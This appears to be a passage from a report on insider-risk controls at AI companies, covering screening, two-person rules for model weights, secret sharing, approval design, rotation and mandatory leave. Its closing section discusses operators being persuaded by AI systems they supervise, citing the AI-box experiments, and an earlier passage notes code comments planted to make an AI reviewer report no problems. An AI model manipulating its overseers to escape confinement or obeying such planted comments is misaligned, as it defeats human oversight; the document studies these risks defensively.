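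Screening works better when it looks for problems more common than betrayal. Suppose that 25 of the 500 employees have an illness, an addiction or a personal crisis that seriously affects their judgement. A test that flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else would flag 20 of the 25 and about 48 others. About 29% of the flags would be right, compared with 1.6% when the company was looking for a traitor. Employees with these problems may make dangerous mistakes without meaning harm, and they may be easier to manipulate. NSABB accepted that tests often detect major mental illness but found no good way to measure vulnerability to coercion.

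Deterrence is harder to assess. A would-be thief may not apply for a job that requires a long interview with a psychologist, and the company would never know. The 2003 committee thought polygraph programmes probably deter some wrongdoing and prompt some confessions. Although it found many anecdotes about confessions, it found no direct scientific evidence of either benefit. Both effects depend on people believing that the test works, and there was no evidence that a real polygraph draws out more confessions than a fake one that people believe is real. AI researchers can read the studies, so a company should not count on them believing this.

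Testing can also make a company less safe if managers trust it too much. The National Research Council's 2009 committee cited an example from the professional body for industrial psychologists, in which an employer that introduces an integrity test may stop using video cameras, and thefts may then go up. An AI company would make the same mistake if it let custodians work alone with the weights because they had passed their evaluation, since even an evaluation that caught 80% of insiders would miss one in five.

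Screening is easiest to defend if a flag leads to a conversation. The 2003 committee advised that agencies using polygraphs should treat a failed test only as a reason to look further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Spending three and a half hours with each of the 51 flagged people would take a clinician about 180 hours, or a little over four working weeks. Most of those conversations would turn up nothing, or a problem the company can help with, such as poor sleep or a bereavement. The 2009 committee also favored helping people who show signs of trouble over excluding them automatically, although it relied on case studies rather than trials.

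Even a conversation can harm the employee. Baweja and colleagues warn that mental health screening can increase stigma and lead people to avoid treatment. An employee who expects a flag to end their career will also learn to give bland answers. Flagged employees should talk to a clinician who doesn't report to their manager, and should keep their access in the meantime unless the clinician finds a reason it would be unsafe.

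## Requiring two people for critical actions

Screening will miss some insiders, so a company also needs to limit what any employee can do alone. The usual method is two-person control, which requires two people for critical actions. It protects against an employee who became a threat after passing every check, and against a hacker who has stolen one employee's credentials. It also catches some mistakes.

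### The nuclear rule

Two-person control comes from the US nuclear arsenal. Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* quotes a former RAND analyst's recollection that US nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to one. The analyst's study recommended coded locks and having two people in charge of critical controls at all times. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, by the late 1950s firing any nuclear weapon required two people to act simultaneously, which reduced the risk from one deranged officer. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the two launch keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

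The modern two-person rule covers more than launches. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task and be able to spot a wrong step by the other, so a guard at the door can't serve as the second person.

After the Germanwings crash, many airlines adopted a weaker version of the two-person rule, requiring a member of the cabin crew to enter the cockpit whenever one pilot left it. A flight attendant could have let a locked-out captain back in, but might not have noticed that the other pilot had set the autopilot to descend. German airlines had dropped the rule by 2017.

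### Presence, approval, separate duties and split keys

Companies involve a second person in several ways, each suited to different work. In two-person presence, the version used in nuclear security, both people are in the room and watch each other. It makes sense for physical work, such as replacing a disk that holds model weights.

Under dual approval, one person requests an action and another approves it, perhaps from a different building. This costs much less than having both people present, but the approver knows only what the screen shows.

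Under separation of duties, one engineer might write a change to a safety filter, a second test it and a third deploy it. They don't have to work at the same time. The protection disappears if one person takes over a second step, as Nick Leeson did at Barings.

A company can also split the key that decrypts the weights among *n* people, so that any *m* of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number. The system draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the height of the secret, and gives each person one point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two people can find where it crosses the axis. One person alone cannot rule out any value, because a line can be drawn from their point to any height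 on the axis.

For example, if the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the three people hold 10, 13 and 16. The first two subtract 10 from 13 to find the slope, 3, then subtract that from 10 to get 7. Real systems use very large numbers, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and curves instead of lines when *m* is more than two.

A higher *m* makes theft harder but increases the risk that lost shares will lock the company out. If any two of 12 custodians can rebuild the key, 66 different pairs could steal the weights, but the company could lose ten shares and still decrypt them. If it takes six of the 12, a custodian needs five accomplices to steal the weights, but the company is locked out once it loses seven shares. In either case, special hardware should combine the shares and do the decryption, because if the custodians rebuild the key on an ordinary computer, whoever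 administers that computer can copy it.

### Moving model weights, step by step

Suppose an engineer needs to copy a new model's weights from the computers that trained it to the servers that will run it for customers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) outlines how the company handles any request for access to weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a justification, and gets authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic does not publish the finer details, but a careful procedure would go roughly as follows.

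The engineer fills in a form that names the model version, the source, the destination, the reason and the time needed. A form is better than a chat message because the system can carry out exactly what the form specifies.

The system then picks an approver from the qualified people on duty, because a dishonest engineer who could choose would pick a friend or the most careless colleague. The approver must know enough to recognise a wrong destination, and should not report to the engineer. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires at least one custodian from its top tier to take part in any operation on weights.

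The information shown to the approver matters most. The system should generate it from the command it is about to run, because an engineer could label a request "routine backup" when it would send the files to a server outside the company. The approver needs to know the exact files and their size, the destination and its owner, and whether weights have gone there before. They should then check the reason for the transfer independently, for instance by looking up the release plan or ringing the team that expects the model. A link in the request would only lead to evidence that the engineer chose.

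If the approver agrees, both people sign the same request with their security keys. The storage system releases the files only if it has two valid signatures from different people. If anyone changes the destination afterwards, the signatures no longer match and the process starts again. The permission covers a single transfer and expires after, say, an hour. An automatic service does the copying, so neither person has the weights on their own computer.

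Transfers between sites may need a different method. The SL5 Standard limits how much data can leave a secure area over the network and requires encrypted physical media for anything larger. A company could send the drive with two couriers and release the decryption key only after the receiving site confirms the drive arrived with its seals intact.

The log records who asked, who approved, what the approver's screen showed, how long they looked at it and how much data moved. It should include refusals and cancellations, because an insider could otherwise keep withdrawing and resubmitting a request until the system picks a careless approver. A copy of the log goes immediately to a system that neither the custodians nor their administrators can edit.

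Two-person requirements need separate rules for emergencies. The SL5 Standard repeats a warning from the US standards agency NIST that organisations should consider the risks of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2020) requires two people for planned work on nuclear explosives but exempts emergencies that call for the department's accident response team. A separate order governs those emergencies, and a named official has authority to ensure that the normal rules resume afterwards.

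An AI company could keep a sealed credential that lets one engineer restart servers or restore files in place during an outage at night. Using it would alert the security team. It should not allow anyone to send model weights to a new destination, because repairing an outage almost never requires that. The credential should stop working after a few hours, and someone outside the engineer's team should review each use the next day. If engineers use it every week, the company should fix whatever makes the normal two-person process too slow.

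### Other actions that need two people

Several other actions are harmful enough, or hard enough to undo, to need the same treatment.

| Action | What the second person should check |
|---|---|
| Changing a system prompt | The exact words that change, and how the model answers a set of test questions with the new text |
| Granting privileged access | That the person needs it for a current task, and when it expires |
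| Removing a safeguard, or giving staff a model without safeguards | Who will use the model, for what, on which computers and until when |
| Releasing a model | The safety test results, and that the files about to go out are the ones the testers examined |
| Changing the approval system or its logs | That nobody could act alone after the change |

The last row is easy to overlook. If one engineer can edit the list of approvers, they can add an account they control and use it to approve their own requests.

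The list of actions that require two people should stay short. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs detected errors better than units that double-checked everything. Hospitals that checked selectively may have differed in other ways, so the survey cannot prove that the shorter list was the cause. But the result fits a warning from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, quoted in the survey, that double-checks can become a ritual. At an AI company, engineers make far too many small changes to training code and data for two people to study each one. Automated tests and separation of duties can cover most of them.

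### Stopping a system should take one person

A two-person rule makes an action harder to take. This helps prevent someone from copying a model's weights, but it is dangerous when staff need to switch off a model that is causing harm. If a shutdown needs two people, the second person can prevent it by doing nothing, whether they are asleep, frightened or working with a saboteur.

Suppose two people are authorised to stop a system, and the company has an independent 90% chance of reaching each of them within ten minutes. If both must agree, the company has an 81% chance of being able to stop the system in that time. If either can act alone, the chance is 99%. The company can also reverse a mistaken shutdown by switching the system back on, but it may not be able to reverse what the system does while a shutdown is delayed.

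The Department of Energy's rules for nuclear explosives also make it easier to stop work than to restart it. Three engineers decide together whether a weapon on the production line is "anomalous", meaning that its written procedures no longer cover its condition. Unless all three agree that it is normal, it counts as anomalous and work in that facility stops. One doubtful engineer can therefore halt the work, but restarting it requires a formal review.

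An AI company could let any custodian or on-call engineer stop a model, and require two people to restart it. An angry employee could abuse this to cause an outage, and some customers might depend on the model for important work. The damage would usually be brief, though, and the log would record who did it. The company should also define "stop" narrowly, so that one person can pause a model's answers or a training run, but deleting the weights or switching off a safety filter requires two people, even if somebody calls it a shutdown.

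### The change to Grok's prompt

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI said somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

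xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. By its own account, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes, the change had "circumvented" that process. Evidently the company expected staff to get a review but had not built the system to refuse an edit without one. Because a prompt change takes effect at once, an approval the next morning would have been no use.

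xAI announced three remedies, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could review them. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Only the second remedy is two-person control. Publication lets outsiders notice a suspicious change, provided that the published text is the one actually in use, and the monitoring team could shorten an incident but not prevent it.

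The Decoder reports that xAI gave a similar explanation in February 2025, when it blamed an earlier change on a former OpenAI employee. Engadget notes that the May statement did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Without knowing who made the change, outsiders cannot tell whether a junior employee evaded the reviewers or a senior one ignored them. A technical block would prevent the first but might not prevent the second.

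### Approvers who don't read

Suppose, as in the screening example, that one person in 500 would do harm. If a company pairs people at random and they act independently, both people would be willing to do harm in only one pair in 250,000. This is the main attraction of the two-person rule, but it assumes that an honest approver reads every request and recognises a bad one.

Suppose the approver approves 30% of requests without reading them. The chance that the requester is willing to do harm is 1 in 500. A harmful request then succeeds if the approver doesn't read it, or reads it and is also willing to do harm. The chance of both steps happening is 1/500 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/500), or about 1 in 1,660, which is about 150 times the risk with an approver who reads every request.

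| Requests approved unread | Chance that a pair lets a harmful request through | Compared with a careful approver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 250,000 | The same |
| 1% | 1 in 42,000 | 6 times |
| 10% | 1 in 4,900 | 51 times |
| 30% | 1 in 1,660 | 151 times |
| All | 1 in 500 | 500 times |

Even if approvers sign off on 30% of requests without reading them, the rule still cuts the risk of one person acting alone by about two-thirds. But most of its theoretical benefit comes from checking the last few per cent of requests. A careful approver who is fooled by a well-disguised request adds to the risk just as one who didn't read it does.

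Hospitals have the best evidence on how carefully people check each other's work, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Australia. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with the patients' records.

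Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses complied almost every time, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

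Double-checks that the nurses chose to do appeared to work better. Policy left the choice to them for the other 1,577 doses, and they double-checked 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, and the errors were less serious. Because the nurses chose which doses to check, the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Still, a colleague probably checks more attentively when asked because something seems odd than when asked because a form requires it.

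Results from other studies are mixed. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted errors, the typical participant carried out one of the seven items in a proper double-check. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that double-checking reduced the risk of missed doses by 30%, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one.

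These studies are about mistakes, while an insider would deliberately make a bad request look normal. Approvers at an AI company may therefore miss more than the nurses did. But the rule may deter people who would rather not show their plan to a colleague, and a study of nurses cannot measure that.

The hospital research does suggest how to make a check independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, advises the second nurse to check the prepared dose against the original order, and to look at the first nurse's check only after finishing. At an AI company, the approver could see the command and the destination first, write down what they think the transfer is for, and only then see the engineer's explanation. If the two didn't match, the approver would have reason to call and ask why.

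A company can also measure its unread rate by sending approvers test requests that they ought to refuse, such as a transfer to a server that doesn't exist. The system would block these requests even if somebody approved them. If approvers accept 30 out of 100, the unread rate is about 30%, which the company can compare with the table above. Airports run a similar test when their X-ray machines show screeners images of weapons that are not in the bag. Staff should know that such tests happen, and the company should use the results to reduce the number of requests or improve the display before it blames individuals.

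### Collusion and deference

The figure of 1 in 250,000 also depends on the two people being independent. This is not true of two custodians who work for the same intelligence service, or of two friends who share a grievance. A custodian who has turned can also tell an outside recruiter which colleague is short of money.

A two-person rule gives no protection against two accomplices if the one making the request can choose the approver. If two of 12 custodians are accomplices and the system instead picks the approver at random, a request from one goes to the other only one time in 11, and otherwise to an honest colleague. This protection can vanish at night, when perhaps only two custodians are on duty and the accomplices can arrange to share a shift. Someone other than the custodians should therefore write the rota, and the system could draw the approver from another site. NIST's guidance,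 which the SL5 Standard includes, suggests rotating the duty of approving to make collusion harder. A company could require three people for the few actions that nobody can undo.

Approvers may also agree because they don't feel able to refuse. A junior engineer who gets a request from the head of research at 11 p.m. may assume that the boss has a good reason, or worry about the next pay review. An impostor who takes over a senior person's account would benefit from the same reluctance. Refusing is easier if the approver works in a different reporting line and can decline with one click, which passes the request to a second approver. Managers could also publicly thank people who turn down requests from senior staff, even when the requests prove to be legitimate. These measures don't stop an executive who can order the security team to switch off the approval system, so that risk is a problem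 for whoever oversees the programme.

### Administrators who can go around the rule

An administrator who can read the disks directly, restore a backup elsewhere or change the approval code can bypass a two-person rule enforced by software. Edward Snowden had that kind of access as a contractor at the US National Security Agency. Between August 2012 and May 2013, a contractor in Hawaii took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General.

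The NSA responded with 40 measures, including a two-person rule for access to its data centres and machine rooms. In 2016 the inspector general's auditors examined seven of the measures, visited four sites and concluded that the NSA had only partly put the two-person rule into practice. At three of the sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, they found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys. Requiring two people to enter a room gives much less protection if anyone inside can open any rack.

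The audit found similar gaps in the measures that the rule depends on. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. It had kept the figure in a manual spreadsheet that it no longer had. It then withdrew many users' access and made them reapply, but the number of privileged users rose steadily afterwards. By June 2015 the agency had told Congress that 34 of the 40 measures were complete, although some were only partly done. An NSA official told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks.

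The published audit is heavily redacted, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) points out, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the remaining gaps were. The NSA objected that no measure could remove all insider risk and that it had worked under great urgency. But the problem seems to have lasted. A news report copied to the Interesting People mailing list describes a later review by the NSA's inspector general, which found that the agency had still not carried out plans for multi-person access to data centres and equipment rooms.

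The NSA had legal powers, cleared staff and a recent major leak, and still found the two-person rule hard to apply everywhere, which is not encouraging for AI companies. But a company has the advantage that it can keep its weights in a few places, whereas the NSA has a huge and varied network. The company can also apply a separate two-person rule to the hardware that holds the decryption keys, so that an administrator who copies a disk gets only encrypted files.

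Anthropic's 2025 report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the next steps. Anthropic's security standard at that level also treats "sophisticated insiders" as out of scope, defining them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not promise to stop the people who use the two-party system. Anthropic mainly describes the system's benefit as reducing the chance that one compromised account exposes the weights.

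### Code that nobody has read

Software companies have long required a second engineer to approve changes to important code. Anthropic's report describes extra reviews for some changes to its repositories for model weights and security infrastructure. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the most critical files. Review works if the author understands the code and the reviewer reads it.

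AI weakens both assumptions. An engineer may ask an AI model for a change, glance at the result and send it to a colleague, who trusts the engineer and approves it. The log records two people, though neither has read the code carefully. The volume of code makes this tempting. If a reviewer can carefully read 300 lines an hour and the team's AI tools produce 3,000 lines a day, reading a day's output would take ten hours. An insider could hide three harmful lines in a large generated change and blame the AI if someone found them.

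Companies also use AI to review changes. Anthropic says its model Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and speeds up the re-review of small updates to code that a person has already approved. An AI reviewer may well catch things that a tired person would miss. But if the same model wrote the code, it may miss its own mistakes. Modern US nuclear warheads are designed to avoid this kind of shared failure, with two locking switches that open only to different signals so that a flaw in one should not defeat the other. A company could similarly use a different model as the reviewer.

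Another problem, Thiergart and colleagues warn, is that code can contain text designed to mislead an AI reviewer. An insider might add a comment instructing the model to report no problems. An AI review should therefore supplement a person's approval of sensitive code, not replace it.

The SL5 Standard deals with the volume of code by concentrating human review on the areas that hold the model weights. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run there, and nobody may write code there interactively. Elsewhere on the secure network, AI models can run experiments with code that has not been through full human review, but only in confined environments with few privileges. A company following this approach has far less code for two people to read, and can reasonably expect them to read all of it. It could also refuse any sensitive change of more than a few hundred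 lines, and require authors to explain in their own words what their changes do.

### What the rule costs

Two-person presence is expensive. The SL5 Standard requires two authorised people to be present at all times in its "Red Zones", secure areas that extend well beyond the rooms that store the weights to include researchers' workstations.

Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 full-time staff. If each of them works 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, the company needs ten. At $400,000 a year each in pay and overheads, a single room costs about $4 million a year, and a second site doubles that. The 12 custodians in the earlier example could staff one room but not two. If the company instead opened the room for ten hours each weekday and locked and alarmed it the rest of the time, staffing it with two people would take only 100 hours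 of work a week, or 2.5 full-time staff before leave. Repairs at night would then have to wait for two people to arrive.

Dual approval takes much less staff time. In the hospital study, each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, 30 requests a day would take approvers a little over three hours. Engineers would also lose time waiting for approval. Researchers who run many short experiments would lose the most, which is another reason to give them interfaces that never expose the weights.

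A two-person rule can be unpleasant to work under. Watching a colleague type for eight hours is dull, and bored people stop paying attention. Night shifts are tiring, and some people will resent a rule that seems to treat them as suspects. But the rule protects the staff who follow it. If weights go missing, a custodian who could not have moved them alone is less likely to be falsely accused. A blackmailer also gains less from threatening someone whose access is useless without a second person's agreement.

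## Rotating staff and requiring time away

A two-person rule weakens as the two people get to know each other. After three years of shared night shifts, a custodian may approve a colleague's request because the last two hundred were fine. Rotation interrupts this by giving the role to someone else after a set time. Required time away lasts only a couple of weeks, after which the employee returns to the same job.

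### What each measure can do

Rotation can expose hidden wrongdoing, because a successor has to make sense of the files they take over. It can also break corrupt ties, since an outsider who was paying or threatening the old custodian has to start again with the new one, and colleagues who were covering for each other no longer share a shift. It limits how long anyone bears the strain of the job. It also keeps the company from depending on one person, which matters for security because managers hesitate to suspend somebody they can't replace.

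Mandatory leave provides only some of the benefits of rotation. It can expose wrongdoing and show whether the team can manage without someone, but it won't end an engineer's relationship with whoever is bribing them. However, it costs little, since everyone takes leave anyway, and it doesn't put a new person permanently into a sensitive role.

Rotation and required time away work best against wrongdoing that needs upkeep. An engineer at an AI company might, for example, copy out a little of a model each month within the permitted allowance, or use an unreleased model through an account that nobody else knows about. Neither measure does much about someone who copies all the weights in one night. A hidden trigger in the training data also needs no upkeep, and a successor would find it only by checking the data.

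### Two weeks away from the desk

Banking has the most developed practice of requiring staff to take time away. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) followed a series of large trading losses caused by illegal activity. It still applies, with a small revision made in October 2025.

Under the guidance, a bank first identifies its sensitive jobs, especially in trading and wire transfers. People in those jobs must be away for at least two consecutive weeks, and long enough for all their pending transactions to clear. The bank cuts off their remote access, and colleagues may not carry out their instructions. Somebody else must do their daily work, which the Federal Reserve considers essential for exposing unusual activity. A bank may rotate people between assignments instead of sending them on leave. Managers must document any exceptions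 and tell the internal auditors.

An AI company could copy nearly all of this, but it would need to interpret "instructions" broadly. An engineer may have scheduled jobs and AI agents that run under their account, and if these keep running during leave, the engineer is not really away. The company should suspend them too, and the stand-in should do the work with their own credentials and record everything that stops working. If a script fails when one person's account is suspended and no colleague can explain the script, the company should examine it closely.

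Two weeks may also be too short. Payments clear in days, but an insider who exports data each time a monthly allowance resets could take two weeks off between resets without missing an export. The absence should cover at least one full cycle of every recurring task in the job.

Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at Société Générale, is the usual example of what can happen when nobody insists on leave. He built up unauthorised bets worth about €50 billion and hid them behind fictitious trades, which he had to keep cancelling and replacing before control staff examined them. The bank discovered the bets in January 2008 and lost €4.9 billion closing them. Kerviel had taken four days off in 2007, and he told investigators that this should have alerted his managers, because a trader who won't go on holiday doesn't want anyone else to look after his positions.

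A two-week absence would probably have exposed him, since a stand-in would have had to deal with trades that had no real counterparty. But the bank's control staff had raised more than 70 queries about his trades and accepted his explanations, and a stand-in might have accepted them too.

The case also shows two risks of moving people around. Kerviel had started in the office that processes trades, so he already knew how the checks worked when he moved to the trading desk. A rotation scheme that sends people through every part of a system can teach them the same thing. Moves can also leave gaps in supervision. Kerviel's bets grew enormously in 2007, the year his manager resigned and the desk went more than two months without a permanent replacement.

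The most recent figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Investigators described 2,402 cases for it, from 143 countries and territories. Only 27% of the victim organisations had a policy of job rotation or mandatory holidays, which are counted as a single measure. At those organisations the median loss was $65,000 and the typical fraud lasted eight months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months at organisations without such a policy.

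There are good reasons not to read these correlations as effects. For each of the 18 anti-fraud measures in the survey, organisations that had it had lower median losses than those that didn't, as one would expect if well-run organisations adopted many measures at once. Size also matters, because 32% of organisations with 100 or more employees had the policy, compared with 8% of smaller ones. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the figures cannot show whether rotation stops people from starting one. They also can't separate the effect of rotation from that of holidays.

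ACFE also asked about warning signs and found that the median loss was $250,000 when the fraudster had refused to take holidays, against $104,000 for all cases. Kerviel avoided holidays, but so would an honest, overworked executive. Executives can also steal more than clerks, so the fraudsters' seniority could explain part of the larger loss.

### Breaking corrupt ties

The evidence that rotation breaks corrupt ties comes mostly from laboratory experiments. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), published in a journal in 2004, reported the University of Bonn experiment that most later work builds on. The German government had just ordered regular rotation in offices vulnerable to corruption, and nobody had tested whether it worked.

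The participants, mostly students, played either a firm or a public official for 30 rounds. They earned "talers", a made-up currency that Abbink exchanged for cash at the end. In each round, the firm could offer the official a bribe of up to nine talers, for a fee of two. An accepted bribe was worth three times as much to the official as it cost the firm. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the room. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to drop out.

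The official received the bribe before deciding, so a purely selfish official would have kept it and decided honestly. The firm therefore had reason to offer a bribe only if it trusted the official to return the favour. When the same two people played together for all 30 rounds, that trust could grow, because the firm could reward a crooked decision with another bribe in the next round. To imitate rotation, Abbink paired the players at random each round and didn't tell them who their partner was.

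| | Same partner throughout | New partner at random each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a crooked decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

In the experiment, average bribes were 44% lower with rotation than with fixed pairs, and corrupt decisions were 67% lower. Firms still offered a bribe in about a third of rounds under rotation. The results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, so chance differences between the two sets of participants could have affected the comparison.

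Later experiments found that rotation reduced corrupt behaviour by officials, but they differ on whether it deterred firms from offering bribes. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour when partners changed. German participants who played firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning any bribe they took. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. If this held at an AI company, rotation would not reduce the number of approaches staff receive from outsiders.

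There is very little evidence from outside the laboratory on whether rotation prevents corruption. In *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of research on customs officers written for an anti-corruption helpdesk, Bergin (2023) found that support for rotation came almost entirely from economic models and experiments. Moldova's customs service reported that after it moved 80% of the staff at one office, the office collected more in a week than it had in the previous month. But a sudden change may frighten staff into honesty temporarily, and nobody reported how long the improvement lasted. Bergin also warns that rotation can increase corruption if managers apply it unfairly.

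Real organisations rotate people far more slowly than the experiments did. Five years is the most common term among border agencies in the European Union, and Singapore lets civil servants stay in one post for up to ten years. Five years gives a briber and an official plenty of time to learn to trust each other.

The bribery game also differs from the crime that AI companies fear most, a custodian selling model weights. Its players profited from a long series of small favours, whereas a buyer needs the weights delivered only once. Rotation would still give a recruiter less time. If it takes two years to win over a custodian, a three-year term leaves one year to use them, and a two-year term leaves none. The experiments fit leaks of research know-how better, because a buyer wants a steady supply and has to keep the source happy.

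### What a successor can find

The best evidence about successors comes from a real bank that routinely reassigned borrowers from one loan officer to another. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, found that officers who expected to soon hand over a borrower wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news about whether the borrower would repay. Admitting a problem did less harm to their careers than having a successor discover it.

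So the prospect of a handover had an effect before any successor arrived. An engineer who knows that a colleague will take over the access list next spring has a reason to delete forgotten accounts now and admit to last year's shortcut. But this applies to honest people with something embarrassing to hide, and a thief might respond by destroying the evidence.

Rotation also depends on the successor being able to check the predecessor's work. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied loan officers whose bank had to rotate them, and found conditions in which rotation made performance worse. If an officer's judgement of a borrower can't be verified, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame when a loan goes bad, so both may put in less effort.

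An AI company should therefore rotate the jobs that leave a clear record. Someone who manages keys or grants access leaves a list that a successor can check against the approvals. Leading the training of a new model, however, involves hundreds of judgement calls over many months, and if the model turns out badly after a change of leader, nobody may be able to say why.

### The objection that rotation adds risk

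Every rotation gives one more person the access that the company is trying to restrict. A company that keeps six people in post for six years would need 12 people in total with three-year terms and 36 with one-year terms. Whether this makes theft more likely depends on where the risk comes from.

Some people are a risk from their first day, however short their term, such as a custodian who took the job on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. Other risk builds up with time in the post, because each year brings a new chance of a debt, a grievance or an approach from a recruiter. The table shows both cases, using an invented risk of 1 in 1,000.

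| Length of term | People needed | Chance that at least one turns, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 per person | The same, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 per year of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 6 | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Three years | 12 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| One year | 36 | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Moving from three-year to one-year terms triples the number of people who hold the six posts over time. This triples the total risk if each person brings a fixed amount of risk, but makes no difference if the risk comes from each year of access, because all six posts are always filled.

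Neither column gives a reason to shorten terms, which would make sense only if people became riskier the longer they stayed. For instance, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the first year, 2 in 1,000 in the second and 3 in 1,000 in the third, then three-year terms give a total risk of about 7% over the six years and one-year terms give 3.5%. Risk could rise like this if colleagues stop checking long-serving staff, or if those staff learn where the gaps are. It could also fall over time, because new people make more mistakes.

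The available data do not show whether insider risk rises with length of service. The British study of past insiders suggests that most of the risk arises after hiring, though it probably missed some infiltrators. In the ACFE survey, 10% of fraudsters had been with their employer for less than a year, 45% for one to five years, and 21% for more than ten. The median loss rose from $50,000 in the first group to $200,000 in the last. Calculating the risk for each group would require knowing how many honest employees had served equally long. The larger losses may only reflect that long-serving staff hold more senior jobs.

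Shorter terms mean vetting and training more custodians. Keeping six posts filled for six years takes 36 people on one-year terms, compared with 12 on three-year terms. If vetting and training each person takes three months of working time, the 36 need nine working years and the 12 need three. A test that wrongly flags 10% of harmless people would flag about four of the 36 and one of the 12. At the end of the six years, one-year terms would leave 30 former custodians who know how the protections work, compared with six under three-year terms. Some of the 30 would probably be working for competitors.

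Experience also offers protection, because an approver who has seen a thousand transfers is more likely to notice a wrong destination than one who has seen ten. Short terms would fill the approval rota with people who are still learning what a normal transfer looks like.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader version of the objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which argues that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security. Each extra guard is another person who might be the insider. Guards who know that colleagues are also on watch may pay less attention, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Because rotation adds people one after another, the inattention takes a different form, with each new custodian assuming that the last one checked the access list. Sagan did not conclude that one guard is best, and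 an AI company need not keep the same custodians for life, but it should be able to explain what it gains from each extra person.

### Operators won over by the system they supervise

Unlike nuclear material, an AI model can hold conversations with the staff who supervise it. They may talk to it all day, so some people worry that it could persuade them to help it.

Something like this has happened without the model planning it. In 2022 Google suspended and then dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had been testing the company's LaMDA chatbot for harmful language and had become convinced that it was sentient. He published his conversations with LaMDA, which was far weaker than today's models, and said he had introduced it to a lawyer.

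The worry goes back to at least 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, began running his AI-box experiments. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. The two exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win by refusing to let the AI out. The first two volunteers had been confident that no argument would move them, but both let it out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for much higher stakes, winning one and losing two. He has never published the conversations.

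Five unpublished games against a human are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that a company should not choose operators for their confidence that nobody could persuade them. The rules allowed each game only one gatekeeper and one conversation, so the games could not show whether changing gatekeepers would have helped.

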